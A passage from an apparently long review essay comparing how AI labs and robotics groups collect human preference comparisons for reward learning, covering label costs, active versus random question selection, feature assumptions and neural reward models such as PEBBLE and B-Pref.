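They report no experiment with any of them. Stiennon's project, which involved several of the same people, did switch to batches, but its account of how the summaries were chosen is the exploratory one quoted above. That account explains what they did but isn't an argument against active learning, and neither is the stated reason for InstructGPT's rankings, which was to speed up collection. If researchers don't discuss a method, they may have tried it and given up, or never considered it, and readers can't tell which from the paper.

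The extra computing is a plausible reason for not using an ensemble of reward models, though this is an inference. Training three reward models takes about three times as much computing as training one, which is no longer trivial when each has billions of parameters. Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward model at 6 billion parameters, instead of 175 billion, partly to save computing. But the explanation fits Stiennon's project badly, because the researchers there trained between 3 and 10 copies of each reward model from different random starting points and kept the best one, so they already had the models for an ensemble. However, all the copies started from the same language model and may have shared its blind spots.

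Noise is another possible reason. Stiennon's labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. If everyone errs equally often on every pair, that rate implies an error rate of about 17%, and each label carries at most about 0.35 bits of information. In practice, errors will be concentrated in the close calls, and an ensemble may favour those pairs, as volume removal did at Stanford. This is a guess about the labs' data, not something they reported.

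### The case for volume

The labs' approach has the advantage that collecting labels in bulk is simple. A lab can send thousands of pairs to dozens of people, who each work at their own speed without waiting for a computer to choose the next question. Choosing batches of pairs by the reward model's uncertainty would keep most of this convenience, but it would add a step that can go wrong, and it needs a decent reward model before the first useful choice.

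The labels also remain useful after the model first trained on them is obsolete, because each one records which of two texts a person preferred. Stiennon's first reward model trained on about 10,800 comparisons, which were still among the roughly 64,700 used for the final one. OpenAI published this dataset, and Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons, so other groups could use them. Actively chosen labels can be reused too, but they were picked to fill gaps in one model, and its successor may have different gaps.

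Reward models kept improving as they grew larger and were trained on more data. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single human labeller. Bai and colleagues also found that each doubling of data or model size raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount.

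Filtering the labels after collection mostly failed in Stiennon's project. Labels that people gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model worse. Removing the workers who agreed least with the others didn't help. The team usually collected only one label per comparison because it wanted as many comparisons as possible, even though a majority vote of three agreed with the researchers more often than a single label did (77% against 72%). Bai and colleagues explicitly made the same choice, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering. Their assistant still performed well, although their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

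That is a strong case for collecting a lot of labels when one can afford them, but a weaker case against choosing which comparisons to label. A curve that rises with more random data doesn't show how high it would have been with the same amount of well-chosen data. Each further gain also takes more labels than the last. At 1.1% per doubling, going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels adds about 3.3%, and the next 3.3% would take another 448,000.

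More labels did not always improve the models. In Ziegler's style tasks, models trained on 5,000 labels did as well as those trained on 20,000. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which the researchers attributed partly to noise. They named data quality as the limiting factor in their experiments. If labellers reward copying, collecting another 60,000 labels from them will not correct the problem.

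### Labels without people

The other way to get more comparisons is to have a language model make them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers used human comparisons to train a helpful model but relied on a language model's judgments for harmlessness. In the earlier Anthropic dataset, about 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons were for harmlessness. If those proportions are typical, this change would eliminate a little over a quarter of the human labels, along with the unpleasant work of provoking harmful text.

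AI-written labels weaken the main argument for choosing questions carefully, which is that a person's time is scarce. A developer can get thousands more labels by running the model for longer. But because they all come from the same model, adding more won't average out any consistent bias in its judgments, though it would reduce the effect of random mistakes by a crowd of human labelers.

In Ziegler's experiments, training with an automatic judge worked less well than training on human choices. One model learned to write cheerful continuations from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and another learned from 5,000 human choices. Labellers preferred the second model's text in 77% of cases. The classifier was a small network from 2019 trained on product reviews rather than fiction, so the result is little evidence of how well a modern language model would judge. Similarly, the label counts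 in this section describe models trained up to 2022, so they don't show how developers in 2026 divide the work between people, AI judges and automatic checks.

An automatic check scores each output by a fixed rule, so there are no pairs to choose for people to compare. Whether it can replace people depends on the task. For summaries, the standard rule was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE agreed with Stiennon's labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate people, but only about 50% of the time, the same as chance, once RLHF had improved the summaries. For arithmetic, a program can compare the final number with the known answer. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They hoped other techniques could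 handle honesty, because many sources of truth don't depend on human judgement.

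## What an answer costs: human time, robot time and computing

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two lines of work is how much time and effort each answer takes. Choosing questions carefully has little benefit when answers are easy to get, but a minute of computing to choose a better question may be worthwhile when each answer ties up a robot or tries its owner's patience.

### Thirty-six dollars of labour

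Christiano and colleagues estimate their costs in a footnote. For the Atari games, they rented a virtual machine with 16 processors and an Nvidia K80 graphics card for about $700 a month. A training run took about a day, so each run cost about $25 in computing. Giving 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. That comes to about 3.6 seconds and 0.7 cents per answer.

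"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) concluded that attempts to get by with even fewer labels were "already hitting diminishing returns". The total cost is $61, of which $36 is for labels and $25 is for computing. Halving the number of labels saves $18, or 30% of the total, and halving it again saves another $9. A method that needed no labels would still cost $25 in computing.

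The arithmetic is right, but the estimate leaves out the cost of recruiting the contractors, writing their instructions and checking their work. It also covers a task that runs in a simulator, where Christiano and colleagues say the agent's interactions with its environment are often "radically cheaper" than a person's time. An Atari run of 50 million steps amounts to about 940 hours of play at the speed people watched it. The rented machine finished it in a day, about 39 times faster than real time, which a physical robot cannot do. The simulated backflip took less than an hour of human attention and about 70 hours of practice, so on real hardware the practice would probably have cost far more than the labels.

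### What the roboticists were paying for

Bıyık and colleagues, by contrast, write that it is "difficult and expensive" to get data from people controlling physical robots, and that model-free approaches are therefore "presently impractical". A model-free method learns by trial and error, without a model that predicts what the robot's actions will do. Their examples of such work include the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues.

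Their statement is weaker evidence for the price explanation than it first appears. It is about people controlling robots, so it applies more to someone steering an arm with a joystick than to someone comparing two clips on a screen. They also give no figure.

The Stanford group designed its methods for robots on which data would be hard to collect, but it ran most of its own experiments in simulators. All five realistic tasks that Bıyık and Sadigh timed in 2018 were simulated, and three came from OpenAI Gym, the toolkit that Christiano and colleagues also used. Another clip of Stanford's simulated lunar lander was about as easy to generate as another clip of OpenAI's simulated Hopper. Even in the study with the Fetch arm, the researchers trained the final policies in simulation and then ran three trajectories per method on the real arm.

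Participants in the Fetch study waited 45 seconds at a time, which added up to more than 11 minutes per person. At 4 seconds an answer, a person could compare about 170 pairs of short clips in that time. At Stanford, choosing the question accounted for much of the effort of getting an answer.

### A break-even example

The following calculation shows how good a chosen question has to be to be worth the wait. It is only illustrative, because it combines the labs' answering time (3 to 5 seconds, taken here as 4) with the computing times that Bıyık and Sadigh measured on their driving task, which used different clips and computers.

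A person who takes 4 seconds per answer can answer 1,000 random questions in about 67 minutes. The one-at-a-time method took 79.2 seconds to compute each question, so the same person would answer only about 48 in that time. The batch method averaged 5.5 seconds per question, which would allow about 421 answers. To match random questioning in that time, each chosen question would have to teach the robot as much as about 21 random ones with the one-at-a-time method, or about 2.4 with the batch method.

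The first target is very hard to meet. An answer gives at most one bit of information, so a chosen question can match 21 random ones only if the random ones average less than about 0.05 bits each. Even the earlier lopsided question, on which 1,000 of 1,024 candidate rewards agreed, gave about a sixth of a bit. For the batch method, random questions only have to average less than about 0.42 bits.

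The result also depends on how precisely the robot needs to know the reward. Suppose a car has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, and each question reveals whether the right speed is above or below some value. If the owner always answers correctly, narrowing the range to 1/64 of its original width takes six well-chosen questions, or about 126 random ones on average. With the 79.2-second wait for each chosen question, both methods take a little over eight minutes. Random questions are quicker for a rougher estimate, but narrowing the range to 1/1,024 takes more than two hours with random questions and about 14 minutes with chosen ones.

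But 1/64 of that range is about 0.16 miles per hour, and Bıyık and colleagues give merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour as an example of a choice that people can't make. So in this toy case, the slow method becomes worthwhile at about the point where the person can no longer answer.

When Bıyık and Sadigh compared the methods by time, batch selection learned the reward faster than both one-at-a-time selection and random questions, many of which were redundant. However, they measured computing time and used simulated people. Adding a few seconds per answer should increase batch selection's lead over random choice, which needs more questions. This comparison is better evidence than the break-even calculation that a fast enough selection method saves more time than it uses, at least when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features.

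### Changing the prices

If a random question takes t seconds in total and choosing one adds a wait of c seconds, a chosen question must be worth 1 + c/t random ones to break even, so the wait matters less when t is longer. The table gives the break-even value for several situations. The robot and expert figures are invented: each clip takes 10 seconds to run and 20 seconds to reset, and the expert needs five minutes per answer.

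| Situation | Time per random question | Break-even with 79.2 s of computing | Break-even with 5.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips, person waits | 4 s | 20.8 | 2.4 |
| Short clips, computing overlaps with answering | 4 s | 19.8 | 1.4 |
| Both clips run on a real robot | 64 s | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Expert compares two long texts | 300 s | 1.3 | 1.02 |

With overlap, the computer prepares the next question while the person answers the current one. This barely helps the slow method, because it shortens the 79.2-second wait by only 4 seconds. The number of answers in 67 minutes rises from 48 to 50 for the slow method and from 421 to 727 for the batch method. On the mountain car task, where successive elimination took 3.8 seconds per question, the wait would disappear.

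The drawback is that the computer then chooses each question without knowing the latest answers. Bıyık and Sadigh also point out that the one-at-a-time method can't compute several questions in parallel. A robot could prepare a next question for each of the two possible answers and discard the one it doesn't need, but this would double the computing.

The OpenAI and DeepMind method already had this kind of overlap, since its three processes ran in parallel. Waiting time is therefore a poor explanation for why the labs later stopped choosing questions.

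Paying a person to wait also costs more than the computing. At the $700-a-month rate, 79.2 seconds of computing costs about 2 cents. Paying a contractor the minimum wage to wait that long costs about 16 cents, and paying for the 4-second answer costs 0.8 cents.

Running each clip on a real robot changes the comparison more than overlap does. A random question then takes about a minute of robot time, so even the slow method breaks even when a chosen question is worth 2.2 random ones. If the computer also works while the robot moves, the figure drops to about 1.2. When the labeller is a scarce expert, computing time matters little. In 67 minutes, the expert answers 13 random questions or 10 chosen by the slow method. The time each answer takes is therefore a strong reason to choose questions when trials are physical or labellers are experts, and a weak one when anybody can judge a video clip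 in a few seconds.

### One owner or many labellers

A lab can also divide the work among contractors. Ten of them can finish five hours of Atari labels in half an hour, and everyone who uses the finished model benefits from the same answers. But a household robot has to learn how its owner wants the dishes put away, and strangers can't answer for the owner. Five hours of comparing clips is a small expense for a company, but few customers would put up with it. At five hours per home, customers in 10,000 homes would spend 50,000 hours answering questions.

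The computer would also have to choose questions separately for each home, but this is the smaller burden. At 5.5 seconds each, choosing 150 questions takes about 14 minutes of computing. Owners, unlike paid contractors, may also lose patience with answering. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule allows for this, because the penalty for asking a question can depend on how many similar ones the person has already seen.

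Pooling answers goes wrong when people want different things. In the ball-tossing study by Bıyık and Sadigh, three of the ten participants preferred the red basket. If the other seven always chose green and the robot learned one reward from everybody, fitting the logistic model to the 70% share for green would give a reward gap of about 0.85, as if each person mildly preferred green and often changed their mind. The robot would then toss every ball at the green basket. More labels from the same ten people would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't help the three who wanted red.

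On the driving task, however, people's preferences were mostly alike, so a car could start from answers pooled across many drivers and ask each new owner only about the remaining differences. The need to learn one person's taste is a good reason to ask few questions with the tossing robot, but a weaker one with driving, the task on which the Berkeley group first tested its method.

Pooling labels from several people also caused some trouble for the labs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors who labelled the same Atari run may have been inconsistent. They also worked at uneven rates, which can concentrate the labels in a narrow part of the game. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual labelling schedule. But the contractors were all applying the same instructions, so their disagreements were errors to average out, whereas in a home such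 differences may be what the robot has to learn.

### What labels cost now

The 2017 figure is a poor guide to the price of language-model labels, because comparing two long answers takes more time and sometimes more knowledge than comparing two clips of Pong. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe human annotation as expensive, especially in specialist fields and where data are scarce.

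A label costs roughly the labeller's hourly pay multiplied by the time per answer. At an assumed $20 an hour and two minutes per comparison, that is 67 cents. If a doctor charges $150 an hour and takes ten minutes, a label costs $25, as much as the computing for an Atari run in 2017. Needing only a sixth of 5,000 labels would save about $30 at the old Atari price per label and about $104,000 at the doctor's rate.

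Melikidze and colleagues report that, at best, their method of choosing which responses to compare needs a sixth as many labels as random choice. They say it saves annotation but currently needs more computing at the start. For each prompt, 30 language models each write a response, and the method picks two of them for a judge to compare. Random choice needs only two responses per prompt, so replacing six random labels with one chosen label means generating 30 responses instead of 12. Leaving aside the cost of retraining the reward model, this saves money if a label costs more than 3.6 times as much as a response. A label from a person costs far more than that. In their experiments, though, the judge was another language model, and its labels may not cost enough to justify generating the extra responses.

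*RLTHF* (2025) combines AI labels with human labels for selected pairs, 6% of an Anthropic dataset and 7% of OpenAI's Reddit summaries. A reward model trained on a quarter of the data, with these human corrections, then relabelled the whole dataset. Language models trained on the new labels beat those trained entirely on human labels, as well as those trained on AI labels plus the same number of human labels for randomly chosen pairs. Because an AI judge evaluated the models, the results are better evidence that the method produces text an AI judge rates highly than that people would prefer it. If an AI label costs 1% as much as a human one, labelling every pair by AI and 6% again by hand costs about 7% as much as full human labelling.

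Replacing every AI label with a human one helped much more on Anthropic's data than on the summaries. On Anthropic's data, a model trained on labels from people beat the starting model in 55.7% of comparisons, while one trained on labels from GPT-4o did so in 49.2%. On the summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.2%.

### Separating price from the other explanations

In the 2017 ablations, choosing clips by disagreement had no consistent advantage, and a price of $25 per label wouldn't have changed that. Price determines whether saving labels is worthwhile, not whether choosing questions saves any. Cheap labels can therefore explain why the labs felt little pressure to look for a better rule, but they can't explain why the one the labs tried didn't work.

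Finding out how much price explains would require measuring time as well as counting labels. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested several ways of pairing responses when the number of labels is limited. The method that significantly outperformed the others when labels were few picks pairs by approximate information gain and borrows the Swiss system from chess tournaments, where players with similar scores meet in each round. This supports choosing pairs when labels are scarce, but converting the advantage into hours or dollars would also require knowing how long the computing and answering took.

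A more direct test would have real people train the same robot with random and with chosen questions, and record the time spent on computing, robot movement, viewing and answering. The researchers could then compare the quality of the learned behaviour after an equal number of minutes and after equal spending. For each form of reward, they could repeat the test with cheap simulated clips and with clips from a physical arm, to change the price of a clip without changing the form of the reward. If chosen questions did better only on the physical arm, price would be a good explanation for the roboticists' approach. If they did better in both cases with a simple reward and in neither with a neural network, the form of the reward would matter more.

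Another useful test would measure how many questions each new owner still has to answer when the robot starts from a reward learned from other people. For the labs, the missing figure is the share of a training budget spent on human comparisons. If that share were large and a lab still picked its pairs at random, cheap labels could not explain that choice.

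## How much must be assumed about the reward to learn it from few answers

The Stanford robots learned from between 15 and 150 answers per person, but their designers had already fixed most of the reward by choosing its features. A reward that is a weighted sum of four features has only four numbers to learn, while a neural network has thousands or millions. If few answers were enough only because of the features, the labs could not have copied the method without such features, regardless of what each label cost.

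### Four weights or four thousand

With four weights, the robot has to find one direction in a four-dimensional space. If an alignment of 0.95 with the person's true weights is good enough, about 1 in 150 directions qualifies, so the answers have to supply log₂ 150, or about 7.2 bits. With six weights, about 1 direction in 1,900 qualifies, which takes 10.9 bits. At half a bit per answer, the robot needs roughly 15 answers for four weights and 22 for six.

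Each additional weight requires about 1.7 more bits. The reward network that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots has 4,096 weights between its hidden layers alone. Estimating those weights to the same precision would take about 6,900 bits, and so at least 6,900 answers.

Sampling the belief also gets harder. Of 1,000 directions drawn at random in four dimensions, about seven would reach an alignment of 0.95 with the true weights. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all of them would lie within four degrees of a right angle to the true weights. A random walk could in principle find the likelier regions, but the belief over a network's weights has many separate peaks, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the reward. A layer of 64 units has more than 10⁸⁹ equivalent arrangements.

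However, a robot doesn't need to know the weights. Christiano and colleagues taught their robots with 700 labels, a tenth of what this count requires, so the labels cannot have determined all the network's weights. The labels only had to rule out rewards that would have made the robot behave badly, and the training procedure determined which of the remaining rewards the network learned. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many answers a neural reward needs, though it is a better guide to how hard it is to maintain the belief about the reward that the Stanford methods use to choose questions. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, write that the extra parameters of a neural network either prevent active learning or remove its advantage. They give this as a reason for avoiding neural networks but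 do not test it.

### Features that are missing or have the wrong form

Suppose a car's owner dislikes abrupt steering, but the designer listed only speed and distance from other cars as features. If the faster clips also tend to have sharper steering, the owner will keep picking the slower ones, and the robot will infer, with growing confidence, that the owner likes to drive slowly. It will then drive slowly even on a straight, empty road, where it could be both fast and smooth. If abrupt steering is unrelated to the listed features, the owner's answers will look noisy. In either case, the robot won't look for the missing feature, because the acquisition function scores questions only by what they reveal about the weights of the listed features.

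Even with the right features, a reward can be wrong if it combines them in the wrong way. Bıyık and colleagues had a Fetch robot play a version of mini-golf with eight targets, using shot speed and angle as the features. A weighted sum of these can only favour harder or softer shots, and shots further to the left or right, so its best shot is always at the edge of the robot's range. A target in the middle can never score highest. A designer could fix this by using the distance to each target as a feature, but would then have to know where the targets are.

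### A belief over functions

Their solution was a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole reward functions instead of over weights. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The correlation between two rewards is roughly exp(−θd²), where d is the distance between the trajectories' features and θ controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With θ = 1, the correlation is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 and only 0.02 at a distance of 2. When the person prefers A to B, the robot raises its estimate of rewards near A relative to those near B, and learns little about trajectories far from both.

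After each answer, Bıyık and colleagues approximate the belief with a Gaussian centred on the most probable function. Information gain then has an explicit formula, so the robot can score each question without sampling whole functions.

In simulated driving and ball-tossing, with up to 200 questions, the Gaussian process learned better than a linear model when the true reward was a second-degree polynomial of the features. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster and the Gaussian process caught up later. The Gaussian process is more flexible, but it needs more answers to learn a simple reward.

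Ten people then taught the Fetch robot to play mini-golf. Each person scored the targets from 2 to 9, but the robot did not receive these scores. Each also answered 15 questions for each of three methods, answered five random questions to test the predictions, and rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|---|
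| Gaussian process | Chosen | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum | Chosen | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. The flexible model with random questions also got better ratings than the linear model with chosen ones. The researchers report no significance test for that comparison, but the result suggests that a suitable form of reward can matter more than well-chosen questions. The accuracy figures are rough because each person answered only five test questions.

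Most random trajectories in the simulations are dull, such as a car creeping back and forth. Bıyık and colleagues found that when the test set contained many of these, random questions could look as good as chosen ones, or better, so they tested on a deliberately varied set. A varied set is reasonable if the robot has to know the reward everywhere, but it favours a method that selects unusual trajectories.

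With a Gaussian process, the designer must also keep the list of features short. If each feature's range is five times the distance over which rewards stay similar, two features give 25 neighbourhoods to learn about, four give 625 and ten give almost 10 million. Having many features also makes computation heavy, and the researchers write that using the raw trajectory instead of designed features is often unrealistic.

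### One learned feature

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues kept four hand-coded driving features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and added a fifth that a small neural network learned from each person's answers. The reward was still a weighted sum of the features. The researchers suspected that the features in the 2017 driving study had been too coarse to show how its participants differed.

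Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 actively chosen questions, 70 for training the network and 30 for selecting the best training runs. On a further 75 questions, adding the learned feature improved predictions by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. With hand-coded features alone, the best trajectories were almost identical for all but one driver. They varied more with the learned feature, though some of that variation may come from how each network happened to train. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the hand-coded features missed real differences between people.

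The designer still had to choose the network's inputs, which were the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. Distance alone can't show which car is in front, so the learned feature had the same value ahead of the other car and behind it. When Katz and colleagues added an input that distinguished the two, the feature learned for one participant showed a preference for being in front.

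Their robot also chose its questions using only the hand-coded features, so the active learning still worked with a belief over four weights. They trained the network after all the answers were in. Choosing questions by information gain had produced some strange ones, such as a choice between repeatedly crashing and leaving the road to drive backwards. They replaced it with a rule that picks two probable but dissimilar weight vectors and shows the person the best trajectory for each. These questions are more realistic, so they are more likely to reveal preferences about ordinary driving.

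### Neural rewards return to simulated robots

Lee, Smith and Abbeel, another Berkeley group, used no hand-coded features in *PEBBLE* (2021). They used a neural reward model like that of Christiano and colleagues and tried to get more out of each label in two ways.

An untrained robot mostly flails about, and its clips are hard for a person to judge. PEBBLE therefore first trains the robot without any labels, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. It measures this difference by the distance from a state to one of that state's nearest neighbours among past states. The clips a person later judges then show a range of behaviours.

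PEBBLE also reuses old experience, which the training algorithms used by Christiano and colleagues discarded. It keeps everything the robot has done and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. The robot learns more from each stretch of practice, so it needs less practice while the person is teaching.

Lee and colleagues considered choosing questions at random, by ensemble disagreement, or by the entropy of one model's prediction. Like volume removal, the entropy rule has the flaw of favoring pairs of identical clips.

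Lee, Smith and colleagues, including Anca Dragan, who had helped to develop volume removal, then built *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark of two walking and two manipulation tasks. Earlier tests had often used a simulated teacher who never erred, so *B-Pref* added several kinds of flawed teacher. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a reward 20 steps before the end counts only 12% as much as the last one. With both methods using ensemble disagreement and unsupervised practice, PEBBLE beat an updated version of the 2017 method on most tasks, but both often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers. A 10% error rate limits an answer to about 0.53 bits of information, and a network trained on few labels may also fit the errors.

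On the four-legged walking task, teachers that could skip a question or declare a tie were more useful than one that always named the better clip. *Asking Easy Questions* also found a benefit from an "About Equal" option, but the teachers in both experiments were programs.

Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, at Apple, went further in using the robot's own experience. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they trained part of the reward model to predict the next state from the current state and action. This needs no labels, so the model can learn from everything the robot does. A final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the learned features. Researchers at Berkeley used the same form of reward in 2017, but with features listed by a designer.

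The table shows the return under the true reward as a share of what a robot trained on that reward achieves, averaged over training. A program answered all the questions without error. The researchers tested two versions, and the table shows the one that worked on every task.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
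| | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| | 50 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Cheetah running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, claim that 50 labels with next-state prediction match 500 without it on all three locomotion tasks. The figures support this only for four-legged walking. On the other two, 50 labels with prediction fall somewhat short of 500 without it, but come much closer than 50 without it.

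This is still the clearest evidence against a strict version of the second explanation, because 50 answers are within the range of the Stanford studies and nobody supplied the features. The manipulation results point the other way. After 10,000 answers, which would take about 11 hours at the Atari contractors' pace of four seconds each, the robot did less than half as well on the sweeping task as one trained on the true reward. The second version of the method failed completely on both manipulation tasks. Knowing how the world moves may help more with walking, where most of the relevant motion is the robot's own, than with a task whose reward depends on where one object ends up.

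Metcalf and colleagues also kept ensemble disagreement, using three copies of the model. They didn't maintain a belief over the final layer's weights, although that layer's form would make this easier than for a whole network.

### Learning from other tasks first

A robot can also prepare by learning the rewards of other tasks. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), Hejna and Sadigh train a reward model on data from a family of earlier tasks so that it can adapt to a new task from few comparisons. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model is trained to be a starting point that adapts quickly. The earlier data can take any form that is sufficient to estimate each task's reward.

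This replaces the assumption about features with one about tasks. If the earlier tasks all involve moving a hand to some target, a few answers may be enough to locate a new target, because the model has already learned that distance to a target matters. A person who cares about how quietly the robot moves may have to give many more answers if noise made no difference in the earlier tasks. Somebody also had to provide the rewards or labels for the earlier tasks, which is worthwhile if many later users benefit, as with pooled answers about driving.

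*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combines such pretraining with chosen questions. The agent first learns a range of related tasks, then picks comparisons for their information gain to find out which task the person has in mind. On simulated benchmarks, it needed less feedback than the alternatives and tolerated errors better. With this approach, the number of questions needed depends on how many distinct tasks the pretraining covered, not on how many parameters the agent's networks have.

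### Questions about behaviour instead of weights

A robot that chooses questions by information gain can end up asking about differences between reward weights that lead to the same behaviour. For example, if it will only ever work in homes without pets, asking how far it should stay from a dog may provide a lot of information that it can't use. Wilde and colleagues addressed this problem by using regret to choose questions.

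Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify when two rewards count as similar. They might be similar if they predict the same answers, for example, or if they rank trajectories in the same way. Write f(w, w′) for the similarity of two candidates. The robot picks the question that maximises

E[f(w, w′)]

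where the average covers the possible answers and pairs of candidates drawn from the belief after each answer. Information gain is a special case. The regret method requires finding the best trajectory for each candidate reward, whereas this rule only has to compare candidates.

In one experiment, the robot learned 15 weights in one environment for use in another, where the features had a different distribution. In a second, it learned where to hold a spoon by asking about one model of robot arm, for use on a different model. A third experiment used 11 measures, such as readability, to learn a reward for writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum, then applied it to a philosophy forum. The new rule beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. The tests favoured the new rule, since programs gave the answers and each experiment involved a change of setting that information gain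 does not account for.

The rule would suit neural networks in principle, because it ignores differences in weights that don't affect behaviour. But the robot still has to draw samples from its belief to compute the average, and all three experiments had few unknowns. Ellis and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. The rule could also work with an ensemble, but the average would then be no better than the few networks representing the belief.

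### Answers that carry more than one bit

Another way to learn from few answers is to get more information from each one. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which a person chooses between two trajectories of a simulated car and picks the feature most responsible for the choice. With seven features there are 14 possible answers, so each answer can carry up to 3.8 bits instead of one. In simulations with up to 40 questions, the car learned more accurately than it did from comparisons alone. In a pilot with a few people, participants also answered the comparisons much more consistently, possibly because the trajectories they were shown differed in fewer features. This method relies on hand-coded features even more than the original did, because people must also understand them.

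*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets people correct a robot in their own words. The robot shows one trajectory and the person types a correction, such as "move farther from the stove". T5, a pretrained language model, turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and another network does the same for the trajectory. Training adjusts both networks so that adding the two lists gives a third that represents the improved trajectory. The reward model learns to score this third list above the original trajectory's list and above those that other corrections would have produced, since the person could have asked for those corrections and didn't.

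Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan, using 20 rounds of language feedback and 20 of comparisons. Language gave better results, and each answer took 11.3% less time on average, even with typing, because people had only one trajectory to watch. However, eight people found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient.

In a further study with ten people, the robot still chose its questions actively, assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of the learned trajectory features and keeping an approximate belief over the weights. It then trained a neural reward model on the answers. In simulation, this worked at least as well as ensembles, whose networks the researchers suspect were too similar. With real people, choosing trajectories actively gave slightly better ratings than showing them at random, but the difference was not statistically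 significant. The robot showed 20 of only 32 available trajectories, so both methods must have shown many of the same ones.

Hirota and colleagues point out that their network can train without hand-designed features, but they used such features to generate its training sentences. For the spoon task, these were the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success in picking up the spoon. If each correction asks for more or less of one of these, there are only six distinct messages, so a correction carries at most 2.6 bits however it is phrased. Text pretraining also wasn't enough by itself. In simulation, the robot correctly matched sentences to changes in motion 83% to 85% of the time when T5 was trained further on the task, and 73% to 76% of the time when it was left unchanged.

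T5 takes only text as input, while newer pretrained models also take camera images, and some produce robot actions directly. These newer models may therefore already represent more of what people care about. This one study shows that pretraining doesn't make active selection obsolete, but it doesn't show how robots built on the newer models usually get their questions.

### What would show that pretraining can replace features

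A convincing test would use a preference that nobody had in mind during pretraining. Suppose a robot carries mugs, and its owner cares mainly about how far a full mug tilts. Researchers could train three reward models on the same 30 answers from real people. One would use features chosen by a designer, including tilt. Another would put a simple weighted sum on top of a pretrained model, and the third would use the same network without pretraining. They would then compare how well each model predicts new answers and how people rate the robot's behaviour under each.

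If the pretrained model did as well as the designer's features on this and several other tasks, the list of features would no longer be necessary. If it did so only when its training data included descriptions of tilt, somebody would still have had to think of that feature earlier. The researchers should also repeat the test with random questions. If the pretrained model needed only 30 answers to them, that would show that few answers can be enough without choosing the questions.

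## Do chosen comparisons beat random ones when the reward model is a neural network

Choosing a useful question requires knowing where the reward estimate is unreliable. The Stanford robots could calculate this from their probability distribution over possible rewards, but the labs had no such distribution for their neural networks. The labs may have stopped choosing comparisons because they had no good way to tell where their reward models were likely to be wrong. In the 2017 ablation, clips chosen by disagreement had no consistent advantage over random ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish the cause.

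### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

A reward model may predict that a person is equally likely to pick either response because it has seen no labels for anything similar. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels would remove it. The model may also predict 50% because the responses are about equally good and people would split evenly. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this second kind, called aleatoric uncertainty, so a question is worth asking only when there is epistemic uncertainty to reduce.

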